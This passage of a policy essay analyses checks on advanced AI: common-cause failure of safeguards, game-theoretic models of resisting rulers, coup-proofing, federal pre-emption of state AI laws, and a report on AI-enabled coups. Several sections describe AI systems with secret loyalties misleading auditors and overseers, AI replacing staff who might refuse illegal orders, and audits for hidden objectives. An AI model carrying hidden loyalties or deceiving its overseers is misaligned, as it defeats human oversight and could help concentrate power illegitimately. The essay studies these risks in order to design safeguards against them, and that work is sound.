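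The new Democratic majority will find it easier to expose the executive than to legislate against it. Trump can veto its bills and has promised to become "Mr. Veto". But Congress must pass 12 annual spending bills, and the president's Cabinet nominees will need some Democratic votes. Democrats could therefore bargain over the money for a federal AI programme even if they could not enact a licensing law.

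### Why the eighth check adds almost nothing

Engineers have a name for the failure of several safeguards at once for one shared reason: common-cause failure. Suppose each of *n* checks on a dangerous model fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any one working check is enough to stop the model. All of them fail with probability *p*ⁿ. Now add a shared cause, such as one faction's control of every institution, that defeats all the checks together with probability *c*. Either the shared cause occurs, or it does not and every check fails separately. The total probability of failure is:

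*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.05, four checks all fail with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016, which is 5.15 per cent.

| Number of checks | All fail, with no shared cause | All fail, with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.15% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 5.00% |

The second check is well worth having, but doubling the number from four to eight lowers the risk by only 0.15 percentage points. Additional checks reduce only the second term of the formula, which is already close to zero with four checks. They cannot bring the risk below the first term, *c*. Halving *c* to 2.5 per cent would reduce the risk with four checks to about 2.7 per cent, a much larger gain than four more institutions could provide.

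Someone who ignored the shared cause would badly underestimate the danger. They would see from experience that each check fails 24 per cent of the time and, treating the four checks as independent, would put the chance of all four failing together at 0.33 per cent. The true figure is more than 15 times higher. A good record may not correct the mistake, because a shared cause that strikes one time in 20 has a 60 per cent chance of being absent from ten cases in a row.

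In politics, *c* may be far above 5 per cent. Unified government has been more common than divided government since 1832, although it usually weakens Congress's checks without destroying them. A faction can also raise *c* on purpose. If it wants control of a model, it will look for the official who can dismiss every inspector, whereas a flood reaches the one pump room that serves every safeguard in a power station only by chance.

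### What AI's overseers have in common

Some shared dependencies in AI oversight are documented, while others are still conjecture. The White House accord puts a company's board in charge of both its internal review and its external audit, so a board that wanted to hide a problem could weaken both at once. There is no documented case of a board doing this.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger system on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams reports that developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, evaluators inside each company would have access like an employee's, and the government could block unsafe models. These three checks would share some weak points. According to Hot Air, Amodei would let private organisations with government licences serve as evaluators. A president who controlled the licensing agency might then control the evaluators too.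 A developer that falsified its records could mislead both the evaluators and the agency, although the evaluators' access would make this harder. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, warned that the proposal could lead to regulatory capture, with companies continuing dangerous work under "a stamp of approval".

A single act of Congress can also weaken both state and federal checks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. By his account, it would have overridden certain state AI laws and stopped the federal government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

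The evidence for a shared funder is much weaker. Hot Air's opinion column alleges that the outside auditors depend on Anthropic's money and personal connections, but it is a partisan attack and does not establish that any auditor changed a finding to please a donor. Its claim that few people outside the frontier companies have the expertise to audit them is more plausible. If that is true, the developer, the auditor and the regulator might share a blind spot because they hire from the same pool of people, even if nobody paid them to ignore problems. A government that funded several laboratories could also influence them all through one budget.

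Developers already share suppliers, since Elon Musk's company rents computing power to its competitors. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues more broadly that a few firms control the chips, data and computing that advanced AI requires, and that these firms and populist politicians both benefit, for different reasons, from weaker regulators and courts. The article gives no data, but it describes how several checks could weaken without a conspiracy. A cloud company might also use its position against overseers, for instance by cutting off an auditor that ran its tests on the company's machines, though this is conjecture.

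Common investors and security clearances could also undermine the separation between institutions, though this is conjecture. If the same funds owned large stakes in several developers and in the firms that audited them, a damaging audit would cost those funds money twice. Clearances could matter more for a secret military model. The executive branch grants them, so an administration might shut out an inspector, an auditor and a senator's adviser by withdrawing their clearances, without abolishing their offices.

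The most worrying conjecture is that overseers will all rely on the same AI model. Suppose a developer's safety team, an outside auditor and a government inspector each miss one in five hidden flaws. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same flaw 0.8 per cent of the time. If all three accept one model's reading of the evidence, and that model also misses one in five, the figure rises to 20 per cent. Using models from three developers would help, but perhaps less than expected, because the models may share much of their training text. A model with a secret loyalty could also deliberately mislead every overseer. Common Dreams reports that some industry employees fear the newest models are learning to trick people, a fear that may push overseers to depend more on AI.

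### Questions to ask of any two checks

- Could one person dismiss, defund or withdraw the clearances of both?
- Does one election decide who controls both?
- Does either need the other's permission, or its licence, to act?
- Do both depend on the developer for their evidence, or can one of them examine the model and its records directly?
- Where did their staff work before, and where do they hope to work next?
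- Who would lose money if both reported a serious problem?
- Do both use the same AI model, or models from the same developer, to reach their conclusions?
- How often do both miss the same fault? An examiner could plant 100 known faults in test models without telling either body. If each missed 20 and their errors were independent, both would miss about four of the same ones. If they both missed 15, they would have a weakness in common, even if they had no funder, staff or supplier in common.

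## What stops a ruler who ignores the rules

Suppose a judge orders the president to lift a suspension on a developer, and the president refuses. The judge has no troops, so the order works only if other people act on it. Officials have to restart the developer's payments against the president's wishes, Congress has to threaten his budget, and soldiers have to disobey if he sends them to seize the company's data centre. When the government itself breaks the rules, it is little help to equate law with a stable government that can enforce them, a view that *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) attributes to many social scientists.

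### A ruler and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups, A and B, to stay in power. The ruler decides whether to violate anyone's rights, and the groups then decide at the same time whether to submit or resist. A group that resists suffers a loss, and the ruler is removed only if both groups resist.

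Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups each start with 10 and that a group loses 1 by resisting the ruler. The ruler tries to take 4 from each group. A group that submits keeps 6. A group that resists alone loses both the 4 and the 1, so it ends with 5. If both resist, the ruler loses office, which was worth 5, and each group ends with 9. Each group therefore wants to resist if the other will, and to submit if the other won't. Both groups resisting and both submitting are each outcomes that can last, because neither group gains by changing its behaviour alone.

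A shrewder ruler would treat the groups differently. Suppose the ruler takes 4 from B only, keeps 2, gives 1 to A and wastes the remaining 1.

| | B submits | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits** | A 11, B 6, ruler 7 | A 11, B 5, ruler 7 |
| **A resists** | A 10, B 6, ruler 7 | A 9, B 9, ruler 0 |

A now does better by submitting, whatever B does. B can see this and submits too, because resisting alone would leave it with 5 rather than 6. The ruler gets 7, instead of the 5 it would get by respecting everyone's rights.

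A has a reason to help B only if A might need B's help later. Suppose A values each year's income at 80 per cent of the previous year's. If A helps B, the ruler falls and later rulers obey the rules, so A gets 9 now and 10 a year afterwards, worth 49 in all. If A takes the bribe, B will not help A in future, and the ruler can choose a new victim every year. A then gets 11 now and, in each later year, 11 as the favourite or 6 as the victim. If A expects to be the victim half the time, the bribe is worth only 45, so A should help B. The bribe is better only if A thinks its chance of being the victim in any later year is below 30 per cent.

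Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, points out that a leader needs supporters to defeat rivals but may ignore them once the rivals have lost. If the ruler knows that two groups, A and B, will defend each other, violating either group's rights brings the ruler a payoff of 0 and respecting them brings 5. The ruler therefore respects their rights, and neither group has to resist. Weingast calls this kind of limit self-enforcing.

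The groups also have to agree on which acts call for resistance. In the example, B gains by resisting only if A is more than 25 per cent likely to join in. Suppose the law forbids "excessive" seizures, and A considers only one seizure in five excessive. B will then submit every time, even when A would have helped. A clear rule, such as a ban on any tax that parliament has not approved, lets each group predict when the other will act.

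Weingast applies his model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Tories and Whigs, normally opponents, joined forces to remove James II. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed things the crown could not do, which made later breaches easier for both parties to recognise.

A government's promise to use AI "responsibly" is as vague as a ban on excessive seizures. A rule that the armed forces may not use AI against people inside the country without a published court order would be much clearer, because a general, a senator and a developer could all tell when someone had broken it.

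AI developers can be in the position of group A. When the Defense Department threatened Anthropic in 2026, any contract that Anthropic lost would have been available to its competitors. By Weingast's reasoning, those competitors had a selfish motive to defend Anthropic only if they thought they might be threatened next. Ertürk (2019) argues in *Elite Collective Agency and the State* that elites want to deter the state from abusing its power but also rely on it to discipline defectors among themselves. Developers who want the government to punish rivals for skipping safety tests may therefore hesitate to confront it.

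### Several armed forces

In Weingast's model, the ruler falls as soon as both groups resist, but a real ruler may order the army to fire on them. The army may also remove the ruler and take power itself. Many rulers guard against a coup by counterbalancing, which means setting up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the regular army's chain of command so that no force can seize power alone.

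De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that this practice, known as counterbalancing, makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed. She used data on security forces in many countries over time and sixteen case studies. Twelve of the sixteen attempts failed, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of the book that grew out of the article. One possible reason is that commanders of separate forces rarely meet, which makes a joint plot harder to arrange. The case studies gave more support to a second explanation, that some members of a presidential guard fight back because they expect the plotters to demote or disband them. This is close to Madison's idea of tying officials' interests to the rights of their offices.

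However, counterbalancing does not seem to deter coup attempts. De Bruin did not find that it was associated with fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), she attributes these new attempts to resentment within the regular army. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. An armed counterweight also made an attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but an attempt in 1965 turned into a civil war.

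The causation may partly run the other way. The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin acknowledges she cannot rule out that it is rulers who already fear a coup who create new forces. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on recent findings that the success of such measures depends largely on their timing.

A ruler's risk of losing power in a coup depends on how likely an attempt is and how likely it is to succeed. In an invented example, a country has a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the ruler faces a 2 per cent yearly risk of losing power. If a new militia raised the chance of an attempt to 6 per cent but cut the success rate to 30 per cent, the risk would fall slightly, to 1.8 per cent. If the success rate fell only to 35 per cent, the risk would rise to 2.1 per cent.

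In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin says she had never expected anyone to think the book relevant to the United States. Her percentages may not apply to a country with little history of coups. Her explanation of why guards resist applies more broadly, but it depends on the guards being people with something to lose.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

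Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to run the government and workers to produce wealth, and any of these people can refuse to cooperate. In 1973, two senior officials resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A third official carried it out, but the resignations alerted the public. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report, that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do all the work of soldiers, civil servants and other workers, a very small group, or even one person, might seize a state without persuading anyone else to help. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen even in an established democracy, and they identify three developments that would make it easier.

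Singular loyalty means that an AI system openly puts one leader's orders first. "Loyalty" here describes the system's behaviour and does not imply that it has feelings. A head of state who commands the armed forces could argue that military AI should obey him. Designers might also train a system to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first, and in a war the government might deploy it before anyone had settled this. Singular loyalty would matter in civilian agencies too, because governments have many legal powers they seldom use for lack of staff. With enough obedient AI systems, a leader could enforce old laws selectively against opponents.

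This part of the argument is the easiest to believe, because it requires no deception and leaders already like obedient staff. But Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make AI systems follow the law too, especially in the armed forces. People can also see an open demand for personal loyalty and organise against it, as Weingast's two groups could.

An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its institution while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think a senior executive at a leading developer is most likely to arrange this, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might also try. In April 2025, they judged that secretly doing this to a prominent model would be very difficult. They expect it to become easier if AI systems take over AI research, because fewer people would see how each model was made. One compromised generation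 of models could then help compromise the next.

The main question is whether detection improves as fast as concealment, and Davidson and colleagues leave it open. Better AI would help auditors too, but an auditor might have weaker models than the developer it examines, or too little access to the developer's training data.

Exclusive access means that a few people have capabilities that nobody else can match in areas such as cyber offence, weapons design and political strategy. This could happen if one developer pulled far ahead of the others, or if a developer's leaders restricted its best models to themselves, especially once they no longer needed human researchers.

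The evidence is mixed on whether the number of developers will shrink. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of training a frontier model grows about 2.5 times each year, which favours the largest companies. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year, which helps others catch up. In one dataset, the models that cost the most to train came from four groups between 2000 and 2020, and from more than twenty after that. In November 2026, three American companies had new models at or near the frontier.

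A sudden acceleration could change this. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that the first four months after AI fully automates AI research would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A developer four months behind could then face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which came out about three years apart. This is one researcher's estimate, and it assumes that full automation happens.

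The three dangers can reinforce each other. A chief executive with openly obedient research systems could use them to put secret loyalties into later models, and exclusive access to the best models would make those loyalties harder for outsiders to detect. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this sequence with invented scenarios, which show how a coup could happen but give little idea of how likely one is. They do not estimate the probability of the whole sequence.

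### Capability, deployment and rival states

The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. Davidson and colleagues said the systems of April 2025 fell far short of this. A sceptic might see no reason to redesign armies and companies around machines that may never exist, but this objection is weaker for skills that require only software, such as finding security flaws, which Anthropic's Mythos could already do. Replacing soldiers entirely requires better robots as well as better models, so exclusive access to one dangerous capability may come years before robot armies do.

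The size of an AI workforce is also very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and 10 billion copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. They favour the upper end, but the estimate depends on AI matching the brain's efficiency.

Another objection is that armies adopt new equipment slowly and test it carefully. Davidson and colleagues reply that military rivalry could force armies to hurry, and that a coup would not require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have been enough in the past. They cite the 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, the 60 who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and the 10 who carried out Ghana's 1981 coup.

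These examples support the reply less than they appear to. Small coups succeed when the other forces stand aside, because they fear bloodshed, sympathise with the plotters or believe that the coup has already won, so the ten soldiers in Ghana did not have to defeat the army. If AI replaced a tenth of an army, the human soldiers in the other nine-tenths would still have to stand aside. A leader with superior AI might be better at convincing them that resistance was hopeless, particularly if they all relied on the same system for advice, but that advantage would come from persuasion and depend little on the number of robots.

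Gradual automation can weaken the human check on a ruler long before AI replaces everyone. Suppose an illegal order needs ten people to carry it out, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 89 per cent. If AI that never refuses replaces seven of them, that chance falls to 49 per cent.

A foreign power can sometimes reverse a coup, as French troops did when they restored M'Ba to office within days. But no country could easily do the same for the United States. Davidson and colleagues note that outsiders could stop coup leaders who controlled only one state from making their rule permanent. But they warn that a coup in the country leading in AI could eventually give the coup leaders effective control of the rest of the world. Before a coup, rivalry between states probably does more harm than good, because it gives governments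 a reason to deploy military AI before testing it properly.

### AI that follows the law

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or insert secret loyalties. Developers would write these rules into the documents that describe how their models should behave and into their contracts with governments. This would restore some of the resistance that human staff now provide. A system that refused every illegal order would be more reliable than ten officials who might each give in.

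The rule works well when the law is clear, but in a constitutional crisis a president may say that an order is lawful while a court says it is not. An AI system may also know less about the situation than a human officer would, and the person giving the order could give it false information. Davidson and colleagues admit that they do not know exactly which rules would work best. A tie-breaking rule would help, such as treating the latest court ruling as correct until a higher court reverses it. But this would give great power to whoever controlled the courts, and it would not help in the hours before a judge had ruled.

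A military AI system that refuses to join a coup would not necessarily resist one. If it did nothing whenever the law was unclear, neither a faction trying to seize the capital nor the government defending it could use the system. Since small coups succeed when other forces stand aside, an army of such systems might make a coup by a few human soldiers easier.

An audit could check whether a system follows its rules or only appears to. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. Teams that could see the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. An auditor therefore needs access to the training data and the inside of the model, which a developer may call a trade secret and a government may classify. Under the White House accord, a company board with something to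 hide could limit auditors to questioning the model.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend security that protects against a developer's most senior executives. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review the code. They want human teams to keep these roles even when AI could do all the work. This would be expensive, and a developer that dropped this practice might move faster than its rivals.

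Monitoring how an AI system is used after deployment is less helpful in the armed forces than in an office. A developer can review a week of suspicious requests and close an account, but a military system could cause a catastrophe by obeying one bad order. Davidson and colleagues conclude that armies should not deploy such systems until they are far more robust than those of 2025.

### Five suppliers instead of one

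Davidson and colleagues want governments to build military AI from several independent developers' systems. If five developers each supply a fifth of the force, a faction that captures one developer controls only that fifth. This protects the country only if seizing power takes more than a fifth of the force.

Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that a faction gains enough force to seize power when there is one supplier and when there are five.

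| Share of the force a seizure needs | One supplier | Five equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 22.6% |
| 30% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.1% |

If a seizure needs 30 per cent, the faction must capture at least two of the five suppliers, and the risk is less than half what it would be with a single supplier. If it needs only 10 per cent, capturing any one of the five is enough, and the country is more than four times as vulnerable as it would be with a single supplier.

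The coups in Ghana and Dahomey suggest that the share of a force needed for a coup can be well below 20 per cent. It depends mainly on what the rest of the force does. If the other 80 per cent fights back, a faction with 20 per cent should lose, but if the others stand aside, it could win with much less. De Bruin found that human counterweights fight partly because they expect to lose their positions under a new regime. An AI system has no career to protect, so buying from several suppliers wouldn't automatically give anyone a motive to resist. It would mainly make a plot harder to coordinate, which was the weaker of the two effects in De Bruin's case studies.

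The government could instead require each supplier's systems to intervene if another supplier's systems attacked the government. But these systems might start a battle over a false alarm, and even a justified intervention could lead to the kind of escalation De Bruin found among human forces.

The five suppliers must also be independent in practice. Davidson and colleagues warn that separate organisations might all use one developer's AI to design their systems. A flaw in that developer's model could then compromise the whole force, however many suppliers the government had.

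Having several suppliers also does nothing to stop a leader who can command all their systems. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose a separate rule that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials, or need the approval of several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto. This rule seems more important than the supplier rule in a country where the head of state is the most likely threat. But it would slow the response to an attack, which will make generals reluctant to accept it.

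### Sharing capabilities, and keeping the safeguards

If a president has a far better AI adviser than the legislature does, the legislature may not notice what the president is doing until it is too late to stop it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share strategic and general intellectual capabilities with the public or, if that is too dangerous, with many employees, auditors, oversight bodies and both the executive and legislative branches. Congress could then use a model as good as the president's to search for loopholes in an emergency law before voting on it. An older model might be adequate while progress is steady, but if AI could make three years of progress in four months, Congress would need access almost as soon as the president had it.

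Sharing access is riskier for weapons design and cyber offence, because each agency that can use such a model alone is another possible source of misuse. Davidson and colleagues suggest using cyber capabilities first to strengthen the defences of developers, governments and essential infrastructure, while several people monitor their use. Anthropic's delay with Mythos served a similar purpose. For weapons, Davidson and colleagues want substantial oversight by other government bodies, which lets those bodies watch the work without being able to order a weapon of their own.

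A leader who wants to seize power could try to remove all these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but argue that a government cannot change a developer's terms of service on its own. The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic casts doubt on that claim. A developer could still go to court, but it would then depend on the president obeying the judge.

Their argument about opportunism is more convincing. A leader who would never plan a coup from scratch might still attempt one that looked easy, perhaps after an unrestricted AI adviser suggested it. Safeguards that keep such opportunities from arising could prevent many attempts, even if a determined leader could remove those safeguards. They also advise governments to avoid a single centralised project where possible, partly because it would create such an opportunity.

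Removing a safeguard could serve as one of Weingast's bright lines. Suppose the law requires military AI systems to keep logs that Congress and the courts can read, and forbids switching the logging off. A president who switched it off would give legislators, judges, officers and developers the same warning on the same day. They would need to have agreed beforehand on how to respond, and to respond while the president still depended on people who could refuse to work.

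## Federalism as a second division of power

If a president switched off the logs on military AI, people who wanted to resist would need somebody to organise them. State governments could do it, because each already has a budget and a governor, legislature and police whom the president did not appoint. Madison relied on this when he called the division between national and state governments in the "compound republic of America" a "double security". The states could still oppose a faction that had captured every department of the national government, whereas a single republic would have no other government to do so.

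The national government can also restrain a state. Madison thought that if Rhode Island were left to itself, its majorities would oppress people so often that the factions responsible would soon ask for an independent power to stop the oppression.

### States as a counterweight

In *The Federalist 46* (1788), Madison describes how resistance to a federal measure would build. If the measure were unpopular in one state, its people might refuse to cooperate with federal officers, its governor would object and its legislature would create obstacles. A large state could cause serious trouble this way, and several neighbouring states together could cause more than the federal government would want to face. If the measure threatened every state, their governments would write to each other and agree on "plans of resistance". In Weingast's terms, the states would let each group know that the others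 would resist too.

Madison argued that the states could, as a last resort, resist the federal government by force. He estimated that no country could keep more than one in a hundred of its people in a standing army, which for the United States meant 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. Nearly half a million militiamen, under officers appointed by the states, would outnumber them by about 17 to one. This calculation works only while population limits the size of an army. Factories and chips would limit an army of autonomous weapons, and the states have no militia of such weapons.

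States still have the power to refuse to cooperate with the federal government. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot order state officers to carry out a federal programme. If a president wanted local police to feed their records into an AI system that tracked his opponents, a governor could tell them not to. But the refusal would matter little if a federal agency's AI could gather the same information from phones and cameras.

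States also have more power over private developers than over the federal government. California can demand safety documents from OpenAI, but it generally cannot regulate a federal agency's operations without Congress's consent. If a national project took over frontier development, states would therefore lose most of their oversight of it.

Madison thought members of Congress would bring a "local spirit" to Washington and be reluctant to invade the rights of their states. In 2025 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, proposed a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) recounts that 99 senators rejected the proposal by voting for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. According to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), she was instrumental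 in defeating the proposal, which was also President Trump's policy. On this vote, at least, Madison predicted senators' behaviour better than Levinson and Pildes did.

A national swing can, however, change who controls both the federal and state levels of government at once. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the election that gave Democrats both houses of Congress also gave them six more governorships, for a total of 30. The other 20 states would still have governors from the other party.

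### Leaving, and trying things out

Federalism also restrains governments by letting people and firms move. If California's AI rules became intolerable, a developer could move its offices to Texas, and California would lose jobs and taxes. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. But this threat discourages necessary rules as much as pointless ones. Moving also gives residents little protection. A family that leaves a state with lax AI laws may escape its police cameras, but it can still suffer a cyberattack by a model trained there.

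States can also try different laws and copy the ones that work. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy". Such experiments should work well for common, local harms such as chatbot fraud, because officials can compare complaints across states. They work badly for rare disasters. If a type of AI disaster had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, a state with a useless safety law would still have a 95 per cent chance of going five years without one. And if developers train one model for the whole country, a law in one state changes the product in all of them, so there is no unaffected state to compare it with.

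Politics can end an experiment before it produces results. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one based mainly on giving notice. MacCleery (2026) writes in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* that more than 150 industry lobbyists had apparently worked to gut the original.

### Strong enough to police, weak enough to trust

All these benefits depend on both levels of government keeping to their bargain. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (1997), de Figueiredo and Weingast argue that a national government strong enough to make the states do their share is also strong enough to exploit them, while a weak one lets them shirk. Reducing either danger usually increases the other.

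Their model starts with *n* states and no central government. Each state can pay 1 towards a shared good such as defence. Each unit paid produces benefits worth *b*, which all the states share equally. If *b* is more than 1 but *b*/*n* is less than 1, everyone gains when all the states pay, but each state does better by letting the others pay. Suppose that one act of shirking ends cooperation for good, and that states value next year's benefits at a fraction *d* of this year's. When *bd* is below 1, cooperation can last only if the number of states is no more than:

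*b*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *bd*)

With *b* = 1.2 and *d* = 0.8, the limit is six. In a group of 50, each state's payment makes so little difference to its own benefits that the state gains by shirking. Cooperation is even harder if the states cannot see who has shirked.

A central government can solve this by fining shirkers. If it catches half of them, a fine of more than 2 makes paying cheaper than shirking, since paying costs 1. But the central government then holds everybody's money. Suppose it collects 1 from each state, returns *x* in public goods and keeps the rest. If it kept everything, the states would leave. Like the official with a fund to steal from, it will refrain from taking everything only if its future share is worth enough, which requires *x* to be at most *d*. The states will stay only if *bx* is at least 1.

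Suppose central provision is more efficient and raises *b* to 1.5, while *d* stays at 0.8. The bargain can then hold if the centre returns between 0.67 and 0.80 of each unit. At 0.67 the states gain nothing from the union, and at 0.80 each gains 0.2 a year. The states can get the better deal if their constitution gives them a clear line to defend, as in Weingast's model, and they will set that line at 0.80.

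The states get a worse deal if they would lose something by leaving. If secession meant a one-off loss of 1, perhaps because the state would have to buy off an invasion, it would accept a return as low as 0.53, which would leave it worse off than if it had never joined. A stronger centre may provide better defence, but it also increases the loss from seceding, so the states have to weigh the benefits of central power against their own bargaining position. The article published under the same title, de Figueiredo (2005), keeps this trade-off and concludes that a federation survives only if both levels have incentives to fulfil their obligations.

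American states cannot realistically secede, so they need other means of enforcement. *The Robust Federation* (Bednar, 2009) looks to the courts, political parties, voters and the structure of government itself. Governments can also retaliate against each other, but the book's chapter *The Safeguards of Federalism* explains that retaliation does too much damage to work as a deterrent against minor breaches. No single safeguard is enough, but each can make up for another's failures because they respond to different breaches and fail in different circumstances.

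More safeguards are not always better, though. In the chapter *Redundancy*, Bednar notes that a safeguard can misread events or act at the wrong threshold, and so punish too seldom or too often. If a federation punishes too often, its members may start to prefer independence. If each of four safeguards independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly punishing a harmless act, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 19 per cent.

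### What the states have done

Many state AI laws govern how people use AI. In Texas, for example, government agencies and health care providers must tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, AP reports. Fewer state laws cover frontier AI. The main ones are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI says these three share requirements and wants Congress to build on them. Under the national law it proposes, developers would assess their models for severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" because the states would have worked out the rules before Congress adopted them.

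SB 53 has already affected what developers write. According to Zvi, Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with it and kept a separate safety policy of its own, which he takes as a sign that a company can satisfy the law with one document while basing its real decisions on another. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Utah, Fiefia withdrew a bill earlier in 2026 that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, and he plans to reintroduce it.

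### The federal attempts to override them

After the Senate rejected Cruz's proposal, President Trump tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, the central government fines states that shirk. Here the federal government used a similar penalty against states that had passed AI laws when Congress had not.

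The order could not repeal a state law. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but other steps had stalled by May, including the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's law, and Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation already overrides conflicting state laws of this kind. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority.

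In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law that would bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when somebody else uses their product unlawfully. States could still enforce general laws on fraud and child protection, and local authorities could still decide where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026).

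House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then offered the states more in exchange. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes their June draft. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the opinion newsletter amuseonx summarises. Trahan published a revised outline in November.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What federal law would require of developers |
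|---|---|---|
| Cruz, 2025 | Enforcement of AI laws for ten years | Nothing new |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Laws on how developers build AI, for three years | Published safety plans and audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Published safety frameworks and annual audits, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest developers |
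| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Similar duties, with wider incident reporting |

The right-hand column corresponds to *x* in the model, the part of what the states give up that they get back. It was zero in Cruz's proposal. Even a generous promise is worth little if the national government can break it, for instance by appointing officials who never impose a fine. The June draft partly addressed this problem by having its audit duties and its freeze on state laws both expire after three years, so Congress could not let the duties lapse and keep the freeze without passing another law. Trahan's revision protects the states better, because a state with a stricter law could go on enforcing it if federal officials lost interest.

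By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a pre-emption statute. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him. The new Democratic majorities will be too small to override a veto. None of the three speakers at the event with Fiefia and Schruers expected a comprehensive law to pass within a year.

Bednar's safeguards worked unevenly in this dispute. The Senate stopped one attempt, but the courts had not ruled on the executive order's legal theory before Colorado backed down. A lawsuit can evidently lead a state to change its law without a judgment, which helps whichever side can wait longer.

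### One rule or fifty

Supporters of a single national rule cite cost and consistency. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained of 50 different state regimes. Schruers gave an example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also feared that states would define AI products differently and that small businesses would suffer most.

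These complaints are much stronger for consumer products than for frontier models. The June draft reserved its heaviest duties for companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and such companies can afford lawyers in several states. State duties can also differ without conflicting. If New York requires an incident report within three days and California requires one within 15, a developer can send both within three days. Duties conflict when one state requires something that another forbids, and a narrow federal law could resolve that without displacing other state laws.

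Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that states have acted because Congress has not, and that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws. Compliance still costs the companies money, so his argument shows that they can bear the burden, but not that it is worthwhile. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI." During the freeze, a state could not respond to a danger that appeared in the second year, and Congress might not respond either.

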